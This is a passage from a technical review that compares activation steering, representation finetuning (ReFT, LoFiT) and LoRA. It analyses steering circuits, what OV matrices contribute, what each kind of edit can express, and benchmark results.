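Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to these transformed vectors. In Gemma, a steering vector they trained to make refusals more likely decodes to unrelated strings by itself. When multiplied by the OV matrices of individual heads, it decodes to words such as "forbidding", "prohibition" and "never". One head in layer 16 gives synonyms of "forbidden" for all three steering vectors they tried. In Llama, a vector computed from activations is also unreadable until it is transformed in this way.

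At least one head works against the others. Its steering value vector doesn't decode to anything sensible, but the negated vector decodes to words about harm, so the head is removing that content during steering. Cheng and colleagues suggest that representing a concept well in some heads may force other heads to represent its opposite.

These lists are suggestive, but the researchers picked the displayed words by hand from the top 20 for each head. An OV matrix can also turn an unreadable vector into readable words without those words affecting the answer. The freezing experiments are better evidence that the values matter, and the word lists help explain how they might matter.

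### The circuit around the value route

The same study maps which connections carry the steering effect. It treats the model above the steering layer as a graph. An edge runs from the output of one component to an input of a later one, and each attention head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values. To score an edge from $u$ to $v$, Cheng and colleagues estimate how much the steering effect depends on it:

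$$\text{effect}(u \to v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\text{strength } t/T}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the steered model's preferred token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred token. The first factor is the change in $u$'s output. The second is the sensitivity of $m$ to $v$'s input, averaged over ten strengths of the steering vector because the model is nonlinear. The researchers repeat this for every generated token on which the two models disagree.

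They then keep the highest-scoring edges, set all others to their unsteered values, and measure how much of the change in $m$ remains. This measure is like the recovered fraction, but uses the fully steered model instead of the fine-tuned one. Recovering 85 per cent of the change took between 8 and 11 per cent of each model's edges (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen). Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent.

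Cheng and colleagues call these circuits highly localised. The random control shows that the choice of edges matters, but a circuit with 16,100 edges is localised only compared with the whole graph.

Very different vectors work through nearly the same circuit. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared one vector computed from activations with two that they trained using different objectives. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet a larger circuit for one vector contained about 90 per cent or more of a smaller circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. The circuit therefore seems to depend mainly on the model, at least for vectors that enter at the same layer and produce the same behaviour.

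The circuits also provide the main evidence against a pure value-output view. The next table shows where the strongest edges lead for the vector computed from activations.

| Edges into | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Keys | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLPs | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Final output | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

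Far more of these edges go into values than into queries and keys, but about half go into MLPs in every model. The full circuits show a similar pattern. They include 2 to 7 per cent of all possible edges into queries, 15 to 19 per cent of those into values, and 66 to 87 per cent of those into MLPs.

Counting edges exaggerates the difference somewhat, because one edge into an MLP feeds the entire block while the value edges are divided among heads. The ablations do not have this problem and give similar results. Removing the vector's direct effect on MLPs reduces steering performance by 45 per cent, almost as much as removing its direct effect on values. In Qwen, induced refusals drop to 38 per cent without the direct MLP effect, but only to 81 per cent without the direct value effect.

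The results therefore support only a conditional claim, that to the extent refusal steering works through attention, it works through the values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs closely and tested only one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

### Rebuilding a task vector from OV matrices

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, reached a similar conclusion about vectors that represent a task. They trained a vector $\theta$ by gradient descent and added it to the hidden state of the last token, whereas the function vector method builds its vector from head outputs. Over seven tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector in the middle layer reached 83.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 37.3 per cent for a function vector and slightly under 80 per cent for a prompt with eight examples.

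The vector is present only at the last token, so each later head adds

$$a_{NN}\, W_{OV}\, \theta$$

where $a_{NN}$ is the weight that the last token gives to itself. To test whether this is how the vector takes effect, Yang and colleagues computed $W_{OV}\theta$ for every head above the insertion point and added up the results. They rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and inserted it in place of $\theta$ at the original layer.

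In Llama 3.1 8B this substitute recovered much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but failed in Llama 3 70B and both Llama 2 models. Success in five of eight models is encouraging for the view, but the failures are less likely to be due to chance because two of them occurred in different sizes of the same model family.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. The sum leaves out the attention weight $a_{NN}$, so a head that gives the last token no attention counts as much as one that attends only to that token. The sum is also added below the heads it is meant to summarise, so those heads transform it a second time. Yang and colleagues got worse results from a version closer to the model's own computation, in which each layer receives only the contribution of its own heads. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that hidden states differ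 so much in scale between layers that it is hard to scale each layer's contribution correctly.

They tested the MLPs by feeding $\theta$ alone into every later MLP and adding up the outputs. This sum recovered much less of the gain, and combining it with the OV sum brought no improvement. The comparison is unfair to the MLPs. An OV matrix is linear, so $W_{OV}\theta$ is exactly what the vector adds for a given attention weight. An MLP is not, and the effect of the vector on it is

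$$\text{MLP}(h + \theta) - \text{MLP}(h)$$

which can be very different from $\text{MLP}(\theta)$. The test that Cheng and colleagues ran, in which the hidden state stays in place and only the vector is removed from the MLP's input, is much more informative, and it found a large role for MLPs.

An ablation gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues scored each head above the insertion point by multiplying the size of its output by the sensitivity of the correct answer to that output. In all eight models, zeroing the top 10 per cent of heads reduced accuracy far more than zeroing a random 10 per cent. This shows that certain heads are necessary once the vector is in place, but it doesn't separate the role of their values from that of their attention, because zeroing a head removes both. Some of these heads may also matter for the task with or without the vector.

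The important heads attend more to the final tokens than random heads do. This fits the arithmetic for a vector at the last token, since only heads that attend to that token can read it. Random heads give much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, a common pattern in which a head does little.

The route through attention also matters less the later the vector enters. A vector that Yang and colleagues trained for an early layer generally decodes to unrelated tokens, and later layers must turn it towards the answer words. One trained for a late layer usually decodes to words related to the task and raises their logits immediately. On a sentiment task, they could approximate the path from the inserted vector to the final hidden state with a single linear map. Heads with frozen attention would also act linearly, but the map captures whatever the MLPs do as well, so its success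 is not evidence for the OV matrices over the MLPs.

### Directions within an OV matrix

If behaviour does change through OV matrices, it may involve only a small part of each one. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside the matrices of GPT-2 Small using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

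Each part reads the hidden state along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ sets the strength. Substituting this into the formula for a head gives

$$\text{write}_i = \sum_k \sigma_k \Big(v_k^\top \sum_j a_{ij} h_j\Big) u_k$$

so a head always writes along the same few dozen directions, and the input determines only how far it moves along each. For GPT-2 Small there are 64 such directions per head, plus one for the bias terms.

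Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the QK matrices and the two MLP matrices of each layer in the same way. They gave every direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. They tested three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that it is later than one given earlier.

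| Task | Directions switched off | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | – | – | 0.33 |

The learned directions reproduced the model's predictions better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. Switching off 97 per cent of the directions caused almost no loss on pronouns, but the exact-match score of 0.33 on years suggests that keeping so few does not work for every task.

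In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked direction receives its input from a similar prompt with a different answer, so "switched off" is also a loose description there. Like activation patching, the method therefore finds only the directions that distinguish the two prompts.

Some directions have recognisable roles. In head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work had identified as important for the Mary and John task, one direction separates names, which score about +3.5 on it, from action words, which score about −4.4. Another responds strongly to names, especially when they first appear, and a third picks out the first token of the text. On the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues found fixed directions for "he" and "she" and could flip the model's choice by changing only the strength along one of them.

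This makes the value-output view more precise by locating behaviour in a few directions inside heads rather than in whole heads. It gives no reason to prefer values to attention, because the masks also kept QK directions, mostly in heads already known to matter for the task. The study covers abilities that GPT-2 Small already has, so it does not show whether a new behaviour would use the same directions.

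Splitting each head separately may hide part of the structure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces without treating heads as separate units. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. If this is also true of larger models, a simple change in behaviour could look scattered when researchers measure it one head at a time.

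### When attention has to move

The introspection study by Zou and colleagues gives the clearest case in which attention patterns determine the behaviour. A prompt lists ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector to the hidden state at one of them, or at none, and the model has to name the affected position or answer "none". The text is the same in every case, so the model can get the answer only from its hidden states.

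Qwen 3 4B named the correct position 54 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent, on concepts the researchers had selected for being easy to locate. Guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time. A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influence which position it names.

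Evidence from gate heads partly supports the value-output view. The researchers applied the two-part split and removed one part at a time. Removing the value part lowered accuracy more in all three models. However, the value part includes the joint effect of new values and new attention, and attention did change. The vector changes the keys at and after the affected position, and the gate heads' queries respond to those changes. The attention score at the correct position changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much for concepts the model located well as for concepts it located badly.

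Attention is central for router heads, which attend more to the token just after the affected one when the vector is added. Zou and colleagues then added the vector at one position but forced one or two router heads to attend to the token after a different candidate. The position they had redirected attention to became the most frequent answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

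This need not contradict the refusal experiment. A refusal vector is present at every token, so attention heads don't have to locate a particular position, whereas the introspection task consists of locating one. The value-output view is therefore more plausible for changes in attitude or style, which apply to the whole text, than for behaviours that depend on selecting one token among many. This is still a conjecture from two very different experiments, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of behaviour within a single study.

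### What trained LoRA updates write

These studies either add a vector or examine an unchanged model. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA, using 1,024 examples per task, and asked which parts of the trained update carry the new ability.

A LoRA update $BA$ only adds vectors in the space spanned by the columns of $B$, which Sato and colleagues call the adapter's write. This use of "write" is broader than usual because it covers updates to query matrices, which change where heads attend but add nothing directly to the residual stream.

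They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter for a while and recorded the directions in which each matrix wrote. Then they froze those directions and continued training within them. Keeping only two or four directions per matrix worked at least as well as keeping eight in all 12 combinations of task, model and random seed that they tried, but the differences were small. On grade-school maths in Qwen, for example, accuracy was 55.5 per cent with two directions, 54.9 with four and 53.5 with eight.

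A second experiment ranked the directions from all the matrices together and kept the best 32. On the same maths task, Qwen scored 55.3 per cent with these directions and 32.0 per cent with 32 chosen at random. Llama scored 58.6 and 48.2 per cent. Because both sets had the same number of directions, the difference supports the claim that a LoRA update uses its directions unevenly.

Their projection test is less convincing as a control. They took a fully trained adapter and kept only the part of its update that lay within a chosen subspace, without further training. For maths in Qwen, accuracy was 53.1 per cent with the subspace learned earlier in training and 31.3 per cent with a random subspace. But the learned subspace contained 95.9 per cent of the update, measured by squared size, and the random one contained 0.6 per cent. Removing nearly all of an update would probably destroy its effect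 whichever directions it used.

The paper also reports that the most important directions lie in late layers and in the query, output and MLP down-projection matrices. Sato and colleagues trained only those three kinds of matrix, in four late layers, so the design partly fixed this result. It is therefore weak evidence of where fine-tuning would make its changes without these restrictions. They did not train any value matrices, so half of the value-output route was unavailable.

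Within those limits, the results do not favour attention outputs. The researchers removed one direction at a time and recorded which removal did the most damage for each of three tasks in each of the two models. The most damaging direction belonged to an MLP matrix in four of the six cases, to an attention output matrix in one and to a query matrix in one. Removing the query direction, in layer 30 of Qwen, had the largest effect, lowering maths accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, even though the value-output view expects that part of attention to stay the same. Removing the attention output direction lowered maths accuracy by 0.8 points in Llama. These figures average only two random seeds, and the models respond so differently that the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

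## Which fine-tuning changes each kind of edit can express

An edit can score poorly on a test because it cannot represent the change fine-tuning makes, or because training failed to find that change. Algebra can distinguish these two causes before any testing. Only some weight updates have an exact equivalent among activation edits.

### A weight update and an activation shift, to first order

Adila and colleagues start with the MLP. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated version, which expands the hidden state with two matrices instead of one:

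$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, and the entry-by-entry product scales one set of numbers by the other. The down-projection $W_d$ turns the result $m$ back into a vector of width $d$.

Suppose fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly. Ignoring products of small changes, the MLP's output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{FT}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\,c_g \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + c_u \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\,\big]$$

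where $c_g = \phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$ and $c_u = \phi(W_g h)$ measure how sensitive $m$ is to each of its two inputs. If the weights stay the same and the MLP's input shifts by $\Delta h$ instead, the output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\big[\,c_g \odot (W_g\, \Delta h) + c_u \odot (W_u\, \Delta h)\,\big]$$

The bracketed expressions in the two formulas have the same form. A shift can approximate the updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$ if $W_g \Delta h$ is close to $\Delta W_g\, h$ and $W_u \Delta h$ is close to $\Delta W_u\, h$. But the second formula has no term matching $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, which changes the MLP's output for a given internal state. Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit after the MLP can account for fine-tuning updates that an edit before it cannot.

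For example, an MLP of width 2 with one internal unit and $W_d = (1,\ 0)^\top$ writes $(m,\ 0)$, where $m$ is the unit's activation. Changing $W_d$ to $(1,\ 0.1)^\top$ makes it write $(m,\ 0.1m)$. No change to the original MLP's input can produce a nonzero second coordinate.

*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post by Adila and Cooper, states the general rule that a shift before the MLP cannot reproduce any part of $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ that lies outside the set of vectors $W_d$ can output. In a full-size model this rule probably excludes very little, because $W_d$ typically has about four times as many columns as rows, so its outputs normally cover every direction. For any one token, finding a shift with the right first-order effect means solving $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns. This usually has a solution, although the shift may be too large for the first-order formula to hold.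 It is harder to make the edit work for every token, a requirement Adila and Cooper also mention. A simple rule for computing $\Delta h$ from $h$ is unlikely to do that.

The "first-order equivalence" is therefore a similarity of form that holds only under certain conditions. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it is local and may break down when the changes are large.

### Before the MLP, after it, and after the block

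Let $u = h + \text{Attn}(h)$ be the hidden state once attention has added its write. The block then outputs $u + \text{GLU}(u)$. An edit $\delta$ can enter at three sites:

| Site | Block output with the edit | What the edit can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | $u + \delta + \text{GLU}(u + \delta)$ | Attention outputs |
| After the MLP | $u + \text{GLU}(u) + \delta$ | $\text{GLU}(u)$ |
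| After the block | $u + \text{GLU}(u) + \delta$ | $u + \text{GLU}(u)$ |

LoFiT changes the outputs of attention heads, so its edits come before the MLP. Such an edit reaches the block output both through the MLP and through the skip connection, which carries $u$ past the MLP unchanged. The first-order comparison includes only the path through the MLP, so it understates what an edit to the heads can do.

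The sums are identical for the other two sites. Adila and colleagues say in an appendix that the two edits can be the same if $\delta$ may be any function, and that they differ only in what $\delta$ can depend on.

Their main argument for editing after the block uses the oracle edit, which is the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's. They argue that an oracle placed at the MLP would capture only the MLP's contribution and miss changes that arrive through attention and the skip connection. To show how much it would miss, they ran a Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a test in which the model picks one of two options to fill a blank. The magnitude of the MLP's output was 40 to 70 per cent of the block's, depending on the layer. They conclude that steering after the MLP covers at most 70 per cent of the change from fine-tuning.

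The measurement doesn't support that conclusion. It compares the sizes of two outputs, not the sizes of the changes fine-tuning makes to them. Vector lengths also don't add up like shares of a total. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 0.7 have a sum of length 0.99. Most importantly, an edit after the MLP adds to the same sum as an edit after the block, so it can correct an error in $u$ as long as it can compute the correction from $\text{GLU}(u)$. The 40 to 70 per cent is at best a rough guide to how much of the block output such an edit receives as input.

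An edit is still limited by what it takes as input. Adila and colleagues give the extreme case of $W_d = 0$, where the MLP always outputs zero, so an edit that depends only on that output is constant. An edit after the block could still depend on $u$.

Reading the whole block output also has a drawback, because it mixes $u$ with the MLP's output. For example, a model of width one might have $u = x$ and an MLP that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. For $x = 1$, the MLP outputs 1 and the block outputs 2. For $x = -1$, the MLP outputs 0 and the block outputs −1. Adding a second copy of the MLP's output would therefore add 1 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$. An edit that adds $\beta$ times the block output instead adds $2\beta$ and $-\beta$, and no $\beta$ gives both 1 and 0. The best choice, $\beta = 0.4$, leaves a total squared error of 0.2 over the two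 inputs.

Adila and colleagues prove a general formula for this error:

$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X + Y) - A_p X\rVert^2}{\lVert A_p X \rVert^2} = \sum_i w_i \sin^2 \theta_i$$

$X$ holds the MLP's outputs for a set of inputs, and $Y$ holds the matching values of $u$. $A_p$ is the target linear edit, applied after the MLP, and $A$ is the linear edit applied after the block. The weights $w_i$ sum to one, and the angles $\theta_i$ measure how differently the two quantities vary from input to input. In the example, the block outputs are $(2,\ -1)$ and the desired edits are $(1,\ 0)$, so the angle between them satisfies $\sin^2\theta = 0.2$.

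If $u$ and the MLP's output occupy separate subspaces, a linear map can isolate each one, so an edit after the block can match the edit after the MLP with zero error and no increase in rank. Adila and colleagues note that the subspaces usually overlap. Neither site is therefore better for every purpose, though an edit to the block output can use more information.

### Combining a weight update with an edit

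The same mixing appears in a two-dimensional example that Adila and colleagues use to show what weight updates and edits each cannot do. The base model outputs $(x + F(x),\ 0)$, where $F$ is the MLP and computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$. A linear update to the MLP's output can only change the amount of $F$ in each coordinate:

$$(x + \alpha_1 F(x),\ \ \alpha_2 F(x))$$

A linear edit after the block can only rescale the sum:

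$$(\beta_1 (x + F(x)),\ \ \beta_2 (x + F(x)))$$

Three possible targets separate the two.

| Desired output | At $x = -1$ | At $x = 1$ | Weight update alone | Edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x + F,\ F)$ | $(-1,\ 0)$ | $(2,\ 1)$ | Yes | No |
| $(2x + 2F,\ 0)$ | $(-2,\ 0)$ | $(4,\ 0)$ | No | Yes |
| $(F,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | No | No |

Together, the weight update and the edit can reach all three. The weight update first moves $F$ into the second coordinate, giving $(x,\ F)$, and the edit can then combine the two coordinates in any proportion.

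The example is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than against steering. In it, fine-tuning can change only how the block uses a fixed $F$, and Adila and colleagues point out that this limit disappears if $F$ can represent the identity function. One more internal unit would be enough, because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Full fine-tuning can also rescale $x$ by changing the attention matrices.

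In practice, training also tends not to exploit the difference. Adila and colleagues show that when a LoRA update and an edit train together from zero, the gradients can push both towards the same output directions. On Winogrande, the 50 leading directions of the two were nearly aligned in the three layers of a Llama model that they examined. They prevent the overlap by removing from the edit any component that lies in the directions LoRA writes to:

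$$W_2 \;\to\; (I - VV^\top)\, W_2$$

where the columns of $W_2$ are the edit's output directions and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning LoRA's.

### What the oracle requires of an edit

If an edit could match the oracle after every block, the steered model would behave exactly like the fine-tuned one. The corrections have to be calculated in order, because correcting layer 1 changes the input to layer 2. The correction still needed at layer $\ell$ is

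$$\delta h^{\ell} = h^{\ell}_{\text{FT}} - \text{Block}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}\big(h^{\ell - 1}_{\text{FT}}\big)$$

which depends only on how fine-tuning changed that layer's weights. If fine-tuning changed only layer 3, a full correction there, at every token, leaves nothing to correct later.

A method such as ReFT can only produce these corrections if they are a simple function of the hidden state. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle vectors were close to low-rank, but this isn't enough to show that they are such a function, because vectors in a small subspace can still depend on the input in a complicated way. For example, a correction of $|x|\,v$ always lies along the single direction $v$, but it isn't a linear function of $x$. When Adila and Cooper replaced the oracle with the best linear map from hidden states to oracle vectors, the resulting output probabilities were often slightly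 further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were.

This result does not rule out linear edits. A map fitted to the oracle leaves an error at each layer, and later layers can amplify it. Adila and colleagues derive a bound in which normalisation turns an error of size $\epsilon$ into one of at most $\epsilon/s$, where $s$ is the smaller of the two hidden states' standard deviations, and the weight matrices then multiply it further. An edit trained directly on the task can produce hidden states unlike the fine-tuned model's and still give the right answers. In Adila and colleagues' later experiments on Winogrande, linear and non-linear edits trained this way did about equally well in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. Matching the oracle is therefore enough to match fine-tuning, but good task performance requires much less.

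### Which site ReFT edits

The case for editing after the block is based partly on a comparison with ReFT, which the two texts by Adila's group describe differently. The blog post treats ReFT as an edit to the MLP's output before the skip connection. The 2026 paper credits ReFT with finding by experiment that the residual stream is a good site to edit. An appendix to that paper says that "other methods" steer before the skip connection, but doesn't name them.

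ReFT as published edits after the block, at the same site that Adila and colleagues recommend. *ReFT* defines the edit on the hidden state that a layer outputs, calls it a residual stream intervention, and gives example code that attaches it to a component named "block_output".

The blog post's version is still useful algebra, since it yields an exact equivalence rather than a first-order one. Applying the LoReFT formula to the MLP's output $W_d m$ adds

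$$R^\top(W - R)\,W_d\, m + R^\top b$$

which is the same as adding $R^\top(W - R)W_d$ to the down-projection, plus a constant vector. Applied after the block, the formula also adds $R^\top(W - R)\,u$. That part rescales or redirects what the skip connection carries, and no single weight matrix corresponds to it. As *ReFT* observes, LoRA cannot act on the residual stream because the residual stream has no weights.

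Adila and colleagues write their linear edit as $W_2 W_1 h$, which is DiReFT without the constant. LoReFT can represent every DiReFT edit, so it can also represent this one at the same layer and tokens. Dropping LoReFT's requirement that the rows be orthonormal, which they list as an improvement, therefore doesn't let their linear edit express anything new. Only their non-linear version can express edits that LoReFT can't.

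Adila and colleagues probably did not apply ReFT and their own method to the same tokens. They ran ReFT in every layer, but only on the last prompt token or on the first seven and last seven prompt tokens, whichever worked better in tuning. The formula for their own method doesn't specify positions, so the method presumably applies to every token, including those the model generates. Fine-tuned weights also act on every token, whereas a ReFT edit to at most 14 prompt tokens affects the generated ones only through attention.

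*ReFT* suggests that its edits weaken over long answers for this reason. It treats the choice of positions as a defining feature of the method, and says that RED, an earlier method that scales and shifts the hidden state at every token, is better classified as a kind of adapter (a small trained module inserted into the network). By that standard, Adila and colleagues' edit is an adapter too.

They report that it comes within a percentage point of full fine-tuning on average and does better than ReFT. The lead over ReFT is not good evidence that editing after the skip connection is better than editing before it, however they ran the baseline. If they applied ReFT at its published site, the lead must come from the choice of tokens or from training. If they applied it to the MLP's output, as the blog post implies, they changed the site and probably the tokens too, and the baseline was not ReFT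 as published.

### Edits to attention heads

The offsets in one layer add up to a single vector, $s = \sum_i W_O^{i} v_i$. In a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, offsets on three heads restrict $s$ to a subspace of at most 384 dimensions.

If every head in the layer has an offset, the 32 output matrices side by side form one $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $W_O$. As long as this matrix is invertible, the offsets can produce any vector, so they are exactly as expressive as a steering vector added to the attention output. Training would still treat the two differently. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the offsets changes their sum by

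$$\Delta s = -\eta\, W_O W_O^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}$$

whereas a step on the vector itself would omit $W_O W_O^\top$. Training the offsets favours directions in which the output matrix is already large.

An offset $s$ is the same for every token where it enters, but its effect on the block output varies from token to token because it also passes through the MLP, which adds $\text{GLU}(u + s) - \text{GLU}(u)$. The MLP is frozen, so training can influence this variation only through the choice of $s$.

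JoLA's scaling vectors can update a head's OV circuit, which an offset cannot do. Multiplying the head's output by $1 + m$, entry by entry, has the same effect as multiplying the corresponding columns of its output matrix by those numbers. The update is restricted, with only 128 trained numbers per head.

A low-rank edit can match many more updates to the output matrix. Let $z$ be the outputs of all 32 heads joined into one vector, so that attention writes $W_O z$. A linear edit $A$ of this write adds $A W_O z$, which is the same as updating the weights by $\Delta W_O = A W_O$. In the other direction, any update has a matching edit

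$$A = \Delta W_O\, W_O^{-1}$$

and the two have the same rank. If $W_O$ is invertible, a rank-4 LoRA update to the output matrix and a rank-4 linear edit of the attention output at every token can express exactly the same changes.

The down-projection allows this in only one direction. It compresses $m$ from 16,384 dimensions to 4,096. LoRA on $W_d$ can respond to the dimensions it discards, but an edit after the MLP has no access to them.

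The value-output view can express changes that a ReFT edit cannot, most clearly when fine-tuning changes the value matrix. With a new value matrix, a head can bring over information from earlier tokens that the old one would have discarded. A ReFT edit at the current position cannot recover that information unless another component delivers it. Nor can it recover information that a head would bring over only after a change to its QK circuit, but the value-output view assumes that the QK circuit doesn't change.

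### Counting the trained numbers

For the same model, with a width of 4,096 and 32 heads of 128 dimensions per layer, the edits have the following sizes:

| Edit | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Offsets on 32 heads | 32 × 128 | 4,096 |
| Rank-4 LoReFT at one site | 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 | 32,772 |
| Rank-4 LoRA on one output matrix | 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 32,768 |

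LoReFT's matrices $R$ and $W$ have 16,384 entries each, and $b$ adds four constants. A full update to the output matrix trains 16.8 million numbers, and each of the two rank-4 methods trains about 0.2 per cent as many.

Edits with the same number of parameters can express different changes. Offsets on all 32 heads of one layer, 4,096 numbers in total, can replace a steering vector on that layer's attention output. Spreading those 4,096 numbers over 32 layers, with one head in each, gives 32 separate vectors, each confined to 128 dimensions. LoReFT and LoRA are interchangeable at the attention output, apart from LoReFT's constant term, but only if LoReFT edits every token there. As published, LoReFT edits a few prompt tokens after the block.

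Two methods can also train the same number of parameters but spread them over different numbers of layers. For arithmetic in LLaMA 7B, the LoReFT and DiReFT settings in *ReFT* both trained 0.031 per cent as many parameters as the model contains, though one covered every layer and the other only eight.

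## Task scores beside LoRA and full fine-tuning

Training often falls short of what an edit could express in principle, so algebra alone cannot show how well a method works. Benchmark scores help, but they have weaknesses as evidence. Most studies compare edits with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, and most of the scores come from papers that introduce one of the competing methods.

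### LoReFT in its original tests

*ReFT* describes four groups of tests from 2024, all on models that are now old. For commonsense reasoning, the researchers trained each model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks together and scored it on each one. On LLaMA 7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2 per cent and LoRA 74.7, although LoRA trained about 27 times as many parameters. On three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, LoReFT led LoRA by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

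LoReFT's lead is smaller against DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that averaged 78.1 per cent on LLaMA 7B. About half of that lead comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1 per cent and DoRA 84.8. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, DoRA scored 2.1 points higher.

The ReFT paper copies its LoRA and DoRA scores from earlier papers and reports new runs only for its own methods. It criticises much earlier work for tuning hyperparameters directly on the test questions, which was avoided for LoReFT. That tuning would favour the older methods, so LoReFT's real lead could be larger. The commonsense results don't include full fine-tuning.

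On arithmetic word problems, LoReFT loses to LoRA in both models.

| Model and method | AQuA | GSM8K | MAWPS | SVAMP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 18.9% | 37.5% | 79.0% | 52.1% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 7B, LoReFT | 21.4% | 26.0% | 76.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% |
| LLaMA 13B, LoRA | 18.5% | 47.5% | 83.6% | 54.6% | 51.1% |
| LLaMA 13B, LoReFT | 23.6% | 38.1% | 82.4% | 54.2% | 49.6% |

GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school problems, accounts for two-thirds of the gap in the 7B model and more than all of it in the 13B. LoReFT is ahead on AQuA, but AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20 per cent. The gap may arise because prompt edits weaken over long answers, but harder problems also tend to need longer answers, so we can't tell from these scores whether length or difficulty is responsible.

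The instruction-following test does include full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to instructions, and GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LoReFT won 85.6 per cent of the comparisons, LoRA 81.5 and full fine-tuning 80.9. With only 1,000 training examples, about a sixty-fourth of the data, LoReFT still won 81.9 per cent.

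If 1,000 examples are enough to beat full fine-tuning on the whole dataset, the test probably measures style and format more than new abilities. The full fine-tuning score also comes from an earlier paper, so it may be low because of poor tuning.

The last group is GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, on which the researchers trained RoBERTa models with a small classifier on top. In the larger model, LoReFT averaged 88.2 per cent, LoRA 88.1 and full fine-tuning 88.6. In the smaller model, the averages were 84.2, 84.7 and 85.6. The smaller model scored about four points lower with LoReFT than with full fine-tuning on MNLI and QQP, the two tasks with the most training examples, but higher on MRPC and RTE, which have far fewer. A rank-1 edit may have too little capacity for a large dataset. In the larger model, however, the shortfall remains only on QQP.

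### LoFiT with 500 examples or fewer

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with LoRA, ReFT and RED on seven tasks, with at most 500 training examples for each. The tasks were TruthfulQA, MQuAKE, CLUTRR, SIQA (social situations), ARC-Challenge (science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and SVAMP (arithmetic). LoFiT edited 10 per cent of the heads.

| Model and tasks | Base | LoFiT | LoRA | RED | ReFT |
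|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, first three | 40.8% | 75.9% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, first three | 38.8% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, first three | 40.9% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, other four | 52.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, other four | 57.0% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 67.9% |

TruthfulQA counts twice in the averages for the first three tasks because it has two scoring rules. Measured against LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, LoFiT's recovered fraction is 0.97 to 1.04 on these tasks and 0.87 to 0.90 on the others.

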